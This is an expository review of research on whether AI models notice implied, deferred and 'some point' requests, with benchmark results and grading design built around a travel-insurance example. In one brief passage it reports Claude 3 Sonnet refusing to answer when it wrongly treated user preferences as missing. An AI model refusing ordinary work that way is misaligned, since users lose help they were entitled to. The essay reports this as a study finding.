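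People often disagree about the purpose of a remark, even when they use the same definitions. In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages to a chatbot and asked 51 people to classify each one as seeking information, seeking direction (guidance or help), or expressing a feeling or opinion. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is seeking direction, and "I feel so relieved today" is expressive.

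Two readers chose the same class 61% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.41. For a typical message, 72% of readers chose the most popular class, but for the most divisive message only 43% did. Hota and Jokinen had written the messages to fit the classes, so remarks from real conversations would probably divide readers more, especially remarks inside a message about something else.

The researchers didn't show readers their rules for difficult cases. A description of a problem counted as seeking direction if it implied that the user wanted a fix. A rhetorical question such as "Why does this always happen to me?" counted as expressive unless the user clearly wanted a technical explanation. For mixed messages, the researchers asked what a cooperative assistant should do first.

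That last rule is practical but risky in a test of ignored requests. A grader who already thinks a good assistant would mention insurance will conclude that the user asked about it, then fail Reply A for ignoring a request. The classes also don't include notes to oneself. A reader who thinks the Lisbon user wanted nothing would have to call the remark expressive, and Hota and Jokinen expect an assistant to acknowledge even expressive remarks.

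### What models do with indirect requests

Models act on indirect requests less reliably than on direct ones, even when the meaning is the same. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite requests to email assistants as hints, observations or statements of need. An LLM judge then rejected any version that no longer asked for the same thing, so the remaining versions kept every name, date and other detail the assistant needed.

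Indirect wording lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's scores on all three sets of tasks. When the model only had to answer questions from a mailbox, its accuracy fell by 3.2 points, from 92.8%. The losses were larger when it had to take actions with software tools. Its success rate fell by 10.7 points, from 90.7%, on a set of workplace tasks and by 22.4 points, from 52.7%, on a set of multi-turn conversations. Two other models lost 19.7 and 14.3 points on those conversations.

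The small loss on questions suggests the model usually understood the hint. Its main problem was not doing all the work the hint called for. In the multi-turn conversations, the share of necessary tool calls it made fell by 11.3 points, while its rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly.

Older models seem to have had more trouble understanding what indirect remarks mean. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Understanding Korean Indirect Speech Acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that most models were clearly less accurate on indirect speech acts than on direct ones. People did about equally well on both, as did Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the test. Models had more trouble recognizing requests phrased as statements of fact than requests phrased as statements of opinion.

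*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a benchmark that tests the related skill of using a preference the user has revealed without giving an instruction. For example, a user might turn down a restaurant suggestion as too heavy on seafood and later ask which Japanese dishes to try. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by choosing among options, or mentions it in passing in a longer chat about something else.

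In the shortest conversations, Claude 3 Sonnet followed 80% of the preferences users stated, 41% of those revealed by a choice and 19% of those mentioned in passing. With a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences, it followed 99%, 90% and 93%. The model could find and apply the preferences, but it often didn't without a reminder.

Those figures are now mostly outdated because later models did better. When a restaurant question came ten unrelated turns after the user stated a preference, GPT-4o respected 7% of preferences without a reminder, while GPT-4.1 respected 50% and o3 71%. After 300 turns, o3 fell to 5%. Like MultiChallenge, PrefEval always ends with a question that the earlier remark affects, so it doesn't test a case like the Lisbon user's goodbye.

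### What models do when facts are missing

When a request leaves out necessary facts, models usually go ahead without asking for them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested deep research agents, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. To see what people tend to leave out, they looked at 176 cases in which researchers had reworded a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The most common omissions were the question's scope, its technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and scored the agents' answers against the original questions.

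One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across one benchmark, removing every kind of detail cut the three agents' scores by 60% to 65%. The citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so they would have given a reader little warning that the report answered a different question.

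Wen and colleagues used a language model to sort the responses into three groups. An Unaware response does not indicate that anything is missing. An Assume response states an assumption and continues, and an Ask response asks the user a question instead of answering. On 192 responses that people also labeled, the model's labels and the human labels had a kappa of 0.92. The percentages below are for questions with all the removable detail taken out, in the order Unaware / Assume / Ask.

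| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 87.2 / 12.6 / 0.2 | 86.1 / 12.9 / 1.0 | 48.0 / 51.0 / 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 74.3 / 7.6 / 18.1 | 73.1 / 13.9 / 12.9 | 54.7 / 32.6 / 12.6 |
| Tongyi-DR | 92.8 / 6.0 / 1.2 | 84.0 / 15.5 / 0.5 | 80.0 / 18.0 / 2.0 |

In three of the four kinds of stripped question, responses that stated an assumption (Assume) lost more quality than those that didn't notice the gap (Unaware). This doesn't mean the assumptions did harm, because agents may notice a gap mainly when it is serious.

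A user may also supply the missing facts bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, math and summaries, and split them into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a math task, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and only later mentions the purchase price and the cost of repairs. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each task in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

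Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. With all the pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. To see where the rest came from, Laban and colleagues calculated two figures from the ten runs of each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile score

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

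Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. So a model could often still do the task well on a good run, but its results varied far more. Models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that first attempt after the user had supplied the facts. When the system prompt warned that the user might reveal details gradually, performance improved by only about 1%.

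Detecting missing information doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal activity of four small models and made each model ask a simulated user a question whenever the detector found missing information. The models didn't reliably complete more tasks than they did without the detector, and a perfect detector would have raised the success rate by at most 0.08. Most of the remaining problem was in how the models used the user's answers. Huang and colleagues also found that models often stop asking too soon. On logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

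All of these tests begin with a clear request. In the house example, the user asks for a profit figure in the first message, and every later remark contributes to it. The results show that assistants tend to guess instead of asking, but they can't show how often an assistant overlooks a remark that might be a request.

### The risk of rewarding fussy assistants

If graders treat every aside as a request, the assistant that scores best will be one that responds to all of them. People planning a trip say things like "I should really learn some Portuguese" and "I need to stop buying shoes". An assistant that offered a language course and a budget would be tiresome, but it would pass every check for whether the reply addressed the user's remark. In the experiment by Trott and colleagues, readers took bare statements as requests only 16% of the time. If that rate held in chat, an assistant that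 responded to ten such remarks would be intruding about eight times.

Prompting models to look harder for implied preferences can also make them invent some. The reminders that raised scores on PrefEval led some models to attribute preferences to users who had never expressed them. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes treated information about the user's preferences as missing and refused to answer.

The best reply to this objection comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that agents given indirect wording left out necessary work but did not take significantly more unwanted actions. So doing too little currently looks like the more common fault when the user does want something. There is also some evidence that users like assistants to respond to what they imply. Hota and Jokinen showed 29 people pairs of replies, one from a model that had been told the kind of intent behind the message and one from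 a model that hadn't. People chose the informed model's reply 67.6% of the time, though the researchers had picked the pairs from cases where earlier ratings differed sharply.

Neither result fully answers the objection, because every rewritten message in the email tests was a request, so the tests couldn't catch an assistant that mistakes other remarks for requests. To catch that mistake, a benchmark needs a second version of the Lisbon conversation in which the user adds, "My partner's buying the insurance tonight." An assistant that brings up insurance in both versions is reacting to the word "insurance" and should lose marks in the second.

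## When a request for later falls due

A reply can fail a request only if the request applies to that reply. This condition is easy to check for "answer in English", which applies to every reply. It is the hardest of the four conditions to check for "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too", because the user never says when failing to mention insurance would become a mistake.

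Requests differ in which replies they bear on. These examples are all things the Lisbon user might write.

| Timing | Request | Replies it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | "Keep every restaurant under 30 euros a head." | Every later reply that suggests a restaurant |
| At a time | "At six, tell me to ring the hotel." | The first reply from six o'clock onward |
| At an event | "Once we've picked a hotel, work out the metro route." | The reply to the message that settles the hotel |
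| Open | "I should probably sort out travel insurance at some point too." | Unclear |

A standing instruction has no trigger, so the grader only has to check whether it applies. The other three are deferred requests. The assistant can act on a request for a set time only if the software adds a timestamp or provides a clock. Most chat assistants also write only when the user does, so a user who asks for a reminder at six and stays away until eight can't expect it before eight.

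When a request depends on a later event, people can disagree about whether the event has happened. In one task from *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the user lists the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, such as a signed hold or an official notice. Over the next dozen turns, only weaker signs appear, including an unsigned draft and a manager's verbal prompting. The user then asks for a table of quarantine actions because a director wants to forward it. None of the conditions has been met, so the right reply leaves out the table and gives the current state and what is still missing.

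### Prospective memory

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intended action in the future. Pupillo, Martinovic and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of negative affective states on the neurophysiological correlates*, give the example of remembering to return a library book. Psychologists commonly divide prospective tasks into event-based and time-based ones, and a request to do something "at some point" doesn't clearly fit either category.

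Acting on an intention takes several stages. A person forms the intention, keeps it while doing other things, notices that the moment has come, and acts. *An investigation into prospective memory in children with developmental dyslexia* adds a last stage, remembering that the action is done so that the person doesn't repeat it.

Laboratory tests keep people busy between the first stage and the third. In the experiment by Pupillo and colleagues, 63 young adults watched a stream of pictures and judged whether each one matched the picture two places earlier. They also had to press the space bar whenever they saw one of six pictures they had memorized. The review *The effects of licit and illicit recreational drugs on prospective memory* accepted a test as valid only if another task filled the delay and nobody prompted the person to remember.

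The stages apply to a language model only by analogy, because it receives the whole conversation again at every turn. They still help distinguish failures that look alike in a transcript. Reply E, for example, could result from never forming the intention or from missing the moment to act on it.

Even within a single reply, models can miss a deferred instruction more often than a standing rule. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) added further work, such as trivia questions or math problems, to prompts with a formatting instruction. Compliance fell by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points across three models (the abstract gives 2% to 21%). It barely fell for rules about avoiding something, such as a list of forbidden words. It fell most for the instruction to end the reply with a set phrase. With one math problem added, compliance with that instruction fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1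 and by 17 for each of the other two models. These figures are rough because there were only six prompts of each type. Mittal's explanation is that a model can apply "never use a comma" at every word, but has only one chance to add a closing phrase, hundreds of words after the instruction.

A version that put the instruction under a bold heading and ended with a reminder restored compliance to 90–100%. That version also dropped the original writing task, so part of the recovery may have come from the model having less to do.

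### Two points at which to grade

A grader can score a deferred request twice, first in the assistant's reply to the request and again in its reply to the message that makes the task due. In the first reply, the assistant only has to show that it noticed the request.

The scores in the table for the six Lisbon replies assume that the remark asks the assistant to take note of insurance, and that the assistant should address it when the user says goodbye if it is still open.

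| Reply | When the user mentions insurance | When the user says goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| A: Sunday plan only | Fails | Not scored, but leaves the matter open |
| B: offers to look at insurance any time | Passes | Not scored, but leaves an offer standing |
| C: adds 600 words on insurance | Shows it noticed, but does a task that wasn't due | Not scored, but leaves little to raise |
| D: promises a reminder tomorrow | Shows it noticed, but the promise needs its own check | Not scored, but leaves a promise to keep or take back |
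| E: plain goodbye | Not scored | Fails after A, and after D if no reminder can come. Acceptable after B or C |
| F: mentions insurance | Not scored | Passes after A or D. Optional after B, repetitive after C |

An assistant that writes A and then F fails at the first point and passes at the second. One that writes B and then E passes at the first and does nothing wrong at the second. In both cases the user hears about insurance once before leaving, whereas with A and then E they don't hear about it at all. A single mark for the whole conversation can't show at which point the assistant failed.

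### TriggerBench

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the second point. In every task, the user mentions something in passing early on (the "constraint"), and unrelated turns follow. The user then sends a "trigger", a message that is harmless alone but risky in combination with the earlier remark. In the leading example, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, chats about other things, and then says they have arrived. The assistant should remind them to take the cello.

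The benchmark has 488 scenarios in five groups.

| Group | Scenarios | Early remark | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 108 | The user is sharing their screen with a client | They are about to open their bank's website |
| Time | 143 | Cell samples have to go into a centrifuge in 45 minutes | They leave for lunch 38 minutes later |
| Rules | 133 | No takeout order over 50 dollars for two weeks | They ask for a sushi platter at 85 dollars |
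| Interrupted tasks | 56 | They stop writing a staff review to help a cousin with math | The cousin's problem is finished |
| Code safety | 48 | They have switched off an access check while fixing a bug | They ask to release the software |

Zhang and colleagues checked that each scenario was solvable by requiring GPT-4.1 to produce the right reminder from only the early remark and the trigger. They also required the model to fail in five attempts to guess the reminder from the trigger alone, which excluded scenarios where common sense would be enough. An assistant that tells every traveler to buy insurance would appear to follow the early remark in the Lisbon test even if it had ignored it.

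Every scenario has a clean version and an overloaded version, in which the trigger message also contains an unrelated request. Three of the five groups also have a negative version, in which the assistant should not give the reminder because the user has already dealt with the risk or the action no longer breaks the rule. Together, these versions make 1,265 tasks. 440 of the scenarios also have a matched recall question, a direct question about the earlier fact at the end of the same conversation.

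The closing turn of the Lisbon conversation could have the same set of versions.

| Version | What changes | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing: "I think that's everything, thanks!" | Mentions the insurance |
| Overloaded | The user adds, "Oh, what's the Portuguese for 'receipt'?" | Gives the word and mentions the insurance |
| Negative | The user said earlier, "My partner's buying the insurance tonight." | Doesn't raise it |
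| Recall | The user asks, "What did I say I still had to sort out?" | Names the insurance |

GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the intended reminder. On a sample of 104 replies, it agreed with each of two human annotators at least 93% of the time. The following are the percentages of tasks that five of the tested systems got right.

| Model | Clean | Overloaded | Negative | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
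| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8 | 64.6 | 42.9 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 | 83.2 |

GPT-5.2 at high effort gave the reminder on 98% of clean triggers, but it was right on only 44% of the negative controls. On the rest, it warned users about something they had already handled. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such models have developed a tendency to always give the reminder. More reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause in GPT-5.2, since its score on the negative controls was about as low with reasoning switched off. Reasoning did improve its handling of the overloaded triggers.

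The system prompt probably encouraged the habit. It told every model to watch for forgotten objects, approaching deadlines and broken rules, and said that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget. An assistant without that instruction might well stay quiet more often. On a sample of 260 tasks, the researchers tried different instructions on two models. Warning GPT-5.2 that false alarms carry a heavy penalty raised its score on negative controls from 41.7% to 55.0%, but cut its score on overloaded triggers from 92% to 57%. Telling GPT-4o to remind at the slightest hint of relevance raised its score on clean triggers by 28 points, but cut its score on negative controls by 35.

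GPT-4o could still recall the fact but failed to connect it with the trigger. It answered at least 98% of the recall questions correctly even when the researchers stretched the conversation to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On the same conversations, its rate of giving the reminder unasked fell from over 90%, with only the remark and trigger present, to under 40%. The exception was the rules group, where GPT-4o still acted about 90% of the time at full length. In that group the trigger usually repeats words from the rule, as when both mention a takeout order. In most of the other groups, over 94% of remark and trigger pairs share no content word. The insurance remark and its trigger, "I think that's everything, thanks!", also share none.

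For the same reason, search-based memory did not help. One system retrieved the earlier turns most similar to the trigger and passed only those to GPT-4.1. It got 51.6% of all tasks right, against 60.0% for GPT-4.1 with the full conversation. In one case, the user had mentioned an anniversary toast at 4:45 and later asked the time while sorting camera files, and the search returned turns about photography. A system that kept a short list of important facts always in the model's context got 62.3%, slightly better than GPT-4.1 with the full conversation.

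Models also give the reminder less often when they have to work hard just before the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had the Qwen3 thinking model solve a competition math problem between the remark and the trigger. It then gave the reminder about 76% of the time after the shortest solutions and about 40% after the longest. Among solutions of similar length, it gave the reminder more often after correct answers (47.1%) than after wrong ones (37.8%). The researchers interpret this gap as a sign of how much capacity the model had to spare, but the text of a failed attempt may also be more confusing to work from.

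In the main test, a fixed history supplies the assistant's reply to the early remark. When models wrote that reply themselves, they later acted on the remark more often. Zhang and colleagues compare this with people remembering better what they have put into words. It may also help that an acknowledgement repeats the fact in the conversation. Either way, a fixed history that contains Reply A probably makes the closing task harder than a history in which the model wrote something like Reply B.

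### Asking for a heads-up

The TriggerBench remarks are implicit, in that the user mentions the cello but asks for nothing. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters by adding an explicit request to the remark and changing nothing else in the conversation. In the state-tracking group, the user now asked the assistant for "a heads-up" if they seemed to have forgotten. These are GPT-4.1's scores in that group.

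| Version | Remark only | With the added request |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 57.4% | 100.0% |
| Overloaded | 25.0% | 60.2% |
| Negative | 82.4% | 73.2% |

The added sentence is a vague deferred request. It gives no time and names no event, because the researchers avoided hinting at the trigger, so the assistant has to judge when the user seems to have forgotten. GPT-4.1 handled this perfectly on the clean triggers, so vague timing alone didn't stop it from acting. Much of the difficulty came from the user not having asked. The Lisbon remark leaves the timing open in much the same way, but it doesn't include a request.

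Much of the gain disappeared when the trigger message contained a second request. In about four of ten such conversations, GPT-4.1 answered the other question and gave no heads-up, even though the user had asked for one. In the Lisbon conversation, the competing question comes with the remark on the Sunday turn, and the goodbye contains no other question. If TriggerBench's results apply here, Reply F should be the easier of the two acknowledgements to get from a model.

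Results on the negative controls got worse, because when the user asks for reminders, the model also gives more needless ones. The gain on clean triggers was smaller in the time group (58.7% to 81.1%), where the model has to work out from timestamps whether a deadline is close.

The comparison with Lisbon is limited because a cello in a departing taxi leaves little doubt about when to speak, while a goodbye creates no comparable danger. A model that scored 100% here could therefore still write Reply E.

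### Keeping track of what is due

An assistant that can use software tools has to decide when to act as well as when to speak. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests models in a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the model reads a short scene, picks an everyday activity to continue with, and selects from a menu any delayed tasks that are now due. A task may be due at a set time, such as taking medication at 21:00, or when an event occurs, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The menu also contains lures, actions nobody asked for. The model can discover some events only by checking an inbox or another source, and the user cancels or changes some tasks along the way.

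The score has to punish both silence and overactivity. Liu and Gabriel use

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of due actions the model chose, FP the number it chose that were not due, and FN the number of due actions it missed. Suppose ten actions fall due. A model that does six of them and nothing else scores 12 / (12 + 0 + 4), or 75%. One that does all ten along with 20 that weren't due scores 20 / (20 + 20 + 0), or 50%. By the share of due actions alone, the second model would have come out ahead, 100% to 60%.

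The best of eight set-ups, which let the model decide whether to receive periodic nudges to check for changes, averaged 65.1% over eight models. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it, although the abstract gives 65.1% as the score of a GPT-5.4 agent. Forcing a nudge every 30 simulated minutes lowered the average to 57.8%, as the number of actions that weren't due rose from 178 to 489 over the eight runs. No set-up completed more than half of the tasks that the user had changed.

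Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, raised the score to 82.9% with DeepSeek-Chat, which had scored 67.7% without help. Their program stores each intention as a record with three fields: a trigger φ, an action α, and a status σ, which is pending, done or canceled. At step t the set of due actions is

Dₜ = {α : σ = pending, and the evidence at t satisfies φ}

The language model fills in the fields and judges whether a described event has happened, while ordinary code keeps the records and removes finished ones. With the same store, Gemma-E2B, a very small model, rose from 4.2% to 66.2%. All of these scores come from one simulated week with only seven tasks that carry over between days, so small differences between methods mean little.

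The definition is useful even without such a program, because a grader who applies it has to name the trigger and check the status before calling a request due.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with assistants that act too early. If a user asks an assistant to share slides after approval, a later discussion of revisions is relevant to that request but doesn't mean the slides are ready to share. The paper's system, PRO-MEMORY, separates the intention from the decision to act on it. It checks the latest message against the original condition and retires a one-time task once the assistant has acted.

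In one PM-Bench case, the user asks for a call to an insurance desk at a set time, then cancels. PRO-MEMORY waited and dropped the task when the user canceled. Two other memory systems retrieved the task when related messages arrived and proposed the call too soon. Both also kept the task in memory after the cancellation, and one later proposed the call again. Over the whole week, PRO-MEMORY raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 from 52.2% to 76.0% and cut its false alarms from 0.225 to 0.10 per step.

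Reply C resembles the premature call. The word "insurance" is a good reason to recall the topic, and the user may well want those 600 words one day, but their latest question was about Sunday.

### Why a test needs negative controls

A false alarm occurs when the assistant brings up an earlier matter and nothing called for it. As with passing remarks, if a test doesn't check for false alarms, an assistant that always reminds the user will get the best score.

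An assistant that always reminds can still score well on a benchmark with few negative controls. TriggerBench has 976 tasks that call for a reminder and 289 that don't, so this assistant would get 77.2% of all tasks right, more than every system in the results table except GPT-5.2 at high effort. A benchmark should therefore report accuracy on the two kinds of task separately, as Zhang and colleagues do, or weight them equally. Averaging the clean and negative scores gives a score of 75.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.1% for GPT-5.2 at high effort, which reverses their order.

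In ordinary use, settled matters may easily outnumber open ones. Suppose a user has three settled matters for every one they still need to be reminded of. At GPT-5.2's reminder rates of 98% for open matters and 56% for settled ones, only about 37% of its reminders would be useful. This estimate is pessimistic because TriggerBench's negative controls are unusually likely to prompt unneeded reminders.

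Models can also overreact when their task is to update a calendar. In *ProEvent*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) had models read a user's incoming messages and keep the user's timetable up to date. DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 21.9% of the steps that required a change, but it made changes at 96.5% of the steps that required none. Prompting it to consider first whether any action was necessary reduced the rate of unnecessary changes to 40.8%.

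A needless reminder does more harm than a needless sentence in an answer. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a spoken memory assistant, contrasts an unhelpful answer, which the user can ignore and ask again, with an unrequested reminder, which interrupts a conversation that was going well. People switch off assistants that keep interrupting. Timing affects how users receive even good suggestions. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study in which 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate.

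Still, a false alarm and a miss are rarely equally harmful. Reply F takes a few seconds to read for a user who already has insurance, while Reply E could leave a user who has forgotten it with a hospital bill. A grader may reasonably weight the miss more heavily, but the scoring rule should state the weight. Leaving out the negative controls gives false alarms no weight at all.

### Whether "some point" ever falls due

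Taken strictly, a request for later that names no condition never falls due. In Zhao and Wu's record, the trigger field for the insurance would be blank, and no evidence can satisfy a blank condition. Under Bei and colleagues' rule, PRO-MEMORY leaves the field empty if the user gives no condition, and the missing condition is not itself a reason to act. A grader who follows that rule scores the remark only when the user makes it, so Reply A can fail but Reply E can't.

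Yet their system also keeps such an intention pending, and may act on it when a later message gives enough reason. *ProMemAgent* (2026) describes a similar case for an assistant that follows the user's surroundings. A user runs out of oat milk and later passes a grocery store. The user never set a time for buying milk, but this is a good moment for a reminder. In the Lisbon chat, a question about surfing lessons would be a natural time to bring up insurance, and a reply that did so would be hard to call a false alarm.

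If no such opening comes, the task may still have a deadline. *FLUID* (2026), which studies live guidance for people doing practical tasks, treats each piece of help as useful only until the task or the conversation has moved on too far for it to fit, whichever happens first. Similarly, advice on buying the insurance is of little use once the trip is over, and an assistant that can't write first has no further chance to give it after the user's last message.

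That makes the goodbye a plausible trigger, though not a certain one. The user could come back tomorrow, and if the trip is months away there is plenty of time. They may also have dropped the idea. But they wrote "I think that's everything" rather than just thanks, and the assistant has a specific reason to doubt it. The assistant also can't safely assume that the user is keeping track of the request. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* cites a study of healthy people doing a naturalistic task, in which something incidental prompted 67% of the moments when they remembered what they had to do, while deliberate planning accounted for 9%. A one-line mention from a travel planner is the sort of incidental cue that people seem to rely on.

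An evaluator can fairly fail Reply E after Reply A, but the case is weaker than the one against Reply A itself because it depends on the further assumption that the goodbye makes the request due. After Reply B, the user has chosen not to take up an open offer, so a test shouldn't require the assistant to mention it again.

An assistant can also remove the doubt on the Sunday turn by asking, "Shall we look at insurance once the itinerary is done?" Naming a moment helps people too. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* reports an experiment in which people who had made an if-then plan recalled its cue better than cues they had left unspecified, both 15 minutes and two days later. If the Lisbon user answers "Yes, good idea", the insurance request falls due when the itinerary is finished. A reply that only says goodbye at that point fails, and evaluators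 don't have to argue about what "some point" meant.

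## What it takes to acknowledge a request

If the grader decides that the Lisbon user's remark asks the assistant to take note of insurance, the third condition for a failure still needs a standard for what a reply must contain to meet that small request. Replies B and D each do something that Reply A doesn't, but D, which promises a reminder, may leave the user worse off than A.

### When a missing answer counts as missing

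Researchers who study everyday talk have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. Many turns come in adjacency pairs, in which one speaker's turn calls for a response from another. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and a request for compliance or refusal. The usual reference for these pairs is *Opening up Closings*, by Schegloff and Sacks.

Emanuel Schegloff's *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968) had already described what happens when the second half of an exchange doesn't come. Schegloff studied about 500 phone calls to and from the police. In all but one, the person who picked up the phone spoke first. In the exception, that person said nothing for a second, and the caller said "Hello." Schegloff argued that a ringing phone is a summons, and that people repeat a summons when nobody answers it.

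He called the link between the two halves conditional relevance. After hearing the first half, people expect the second, and if it doesn't come, they notice and look for a reason. Someone who calls out a name in the house and gets no answer concludes that the other person is out, asleep or angry.

On this account, "Just a minute, I'll be right there" is a good answer to a summons. By analogy, an assistant can respond to a request before it is ready to act on it, so it isn't excused from acknowledging the request just because insurance isn't due yet.

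But the account also gives some grounds for defending Reply A. People leave countless things unsaid at any moment, and only a few of them count as missing. In a later essay, *Reflections on research on telephone conversation*, Schegloff says that anyone who reports an absence must first establish why the absent thing was relevant. If the Lisbon user had written "Can you help with insurance later?", the question itself would make a response relevant. The actual remark doesn't take that form, so a grader who calls the response missing has to use the rest of the conversation to show why one was relevant.

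### Evidence that a remark got through

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that what a speaker says becomes part of a conversation only once the listener gives some evidence of having understood it. Grounding is the process by which both come to believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes." Clark and Schaefer sort the evidence into five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

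| Evidence | In spoken conversation | In reply to the insurance remark |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker | Nothing equivalent in typed chat |
| A relevant next turn | The listener answers the question | "Does your bank card already cover you?" |
| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh" | "Noted." |
| Demonstration | The listener paraphrases | "So you still need cover for the trip." |
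| Display | The listener repeats the words | "Travel insurance, at some point." |

A nod or a glance is the weakest evidence that someone noticed a request, but it is often enough for an aside over dinner. A chat user sees only text, so an assistant has to write something to show that it noticed.

Carrying on counts as evidence only if the next turn is relevant to what the previous speaker said. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recorded conversations, one person is describing some students when the listener asks what one of them is called. The person goes on to the other students and never answers. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener failed to contribute the question. Reply A passes over the insurance remark in a similar way, since a plan for Sunday is relevant only to the question about Sunday. The comparison isn't exact, because the listener asked a direct question rather than making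 a remark.

The evidence needed depends on what is at stake. People often repeat a phone number digit by digit, because one wrong digit makes it useless. They also try to keep their combined effort low. The insurance remark is short and easy to understand, so a few words should be enough to acknowledge it, and a grader who insisted on a paraphrase would be asking for more than people ask of each other.

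### How often models give that evidence

Two studies with the same first author seem to conflict on whether models acknowledge too little or too much, mainly because they count different things.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model messages in 100 emotional support conversations, 100 English lessons and 100 conversations in which people asked for donations. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the same conversation history, and GPT-4 labeled both versions. The model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. Acknowledgements alone were 83.4% less common. In the emotional support chats, they made up 12.9% of the human messages and about 1% of the model's.

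A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, as with "I see." Reply B wouldn't qualify, because it also plans the Sunday. The result shows that GPT-3.5 rarely sent a message just to show it had understood, and few users of a travel planner would want one.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) also counted acknowledgements that open a longer answer, including those that repeat part of the instruction. It found that assistants in logs from two chat services produced too many of these, "offering a false sense of 'understanding'." Users of those services corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in a third dataset, where a person played the assistant.

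The assistants in the logs also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Reply C, with its 600 words on insurance, would be a typical example.

In the later paper, models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, and so did people playing the assistant. The paper's best-known finding, that models ask a third as often as people, instead compares the models with their own users, who asked in 6% of turns but have a different role in the conversation.

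The 2025 paper also introduces RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from real chats. A model has to ask a question when the message calls for one and answer directly when it doesn't. Seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%. They answered directly in 96% of the cases where that was right, but took the initiative in only 2% of the cases that called for it. Another model chose which messages called for a question by predicting the user's next move. Its predictions were only modestly better than guessing, but Shaikh and colleagues kept only the cases where it had predicted correctly.

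### From silence to doing it now

The replies an assistant could give to the insurance remark can be put in order by how much they take on.

| Reply | Example | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Reply A | Nothing about insurance |
| Bare mention | "For Sunday, bring sunscreen, your passport and your insurance papers." | Very little, since any traveler might get this advice |
| Statement that the matter is noted | "Noted, you still need travel insurance." Reply B also belongs here | The remark registered |
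| Clarifying question | "Do you want a new policy, or to check what your bank card covers?" | The remark registered, and an answer will move it forward |
| Honest deferral | "I can't message you later, so set a phone reminder or ask me here." | The remark registered, and the next step is the user's |
| Promise | Reply D | The assistant has taken the job on, whether or not it can do it |
| Doing it now | Reply C | The assistant treated the job as due |

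For a remark about "some point," the best replies are in the middle of the table, and the two that take on the most can both be mistakes, so the replies aren't ranked by quality.

A reply may mention a topic for reasons unrelated to the user's remark. The word "insurance" in the example could also appear in a reply to someone who had never brought it up. A mention is evidence of acknowledgment only when the reply connects it to what the user said, as "you still need travel insurance" does.

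Reply B acknowledges the remark and leaves it to the user to follow up. It isn't quite an honest deferral, because it doesn't say that the assistant can't message first. That hardly matters for an aside with no deadline, but if the user had asked for a reminder the next day, it would be the most important thing to tell them.

A clarifying question has to ask the user for information. Under the judge prompt that Rosenthal and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, "I can't answer because I don't have your location" doesn't qualify, since it only reports that information is missing. An assistant that writes "Policies depend on your ages" also mentions missing information without asking for it.

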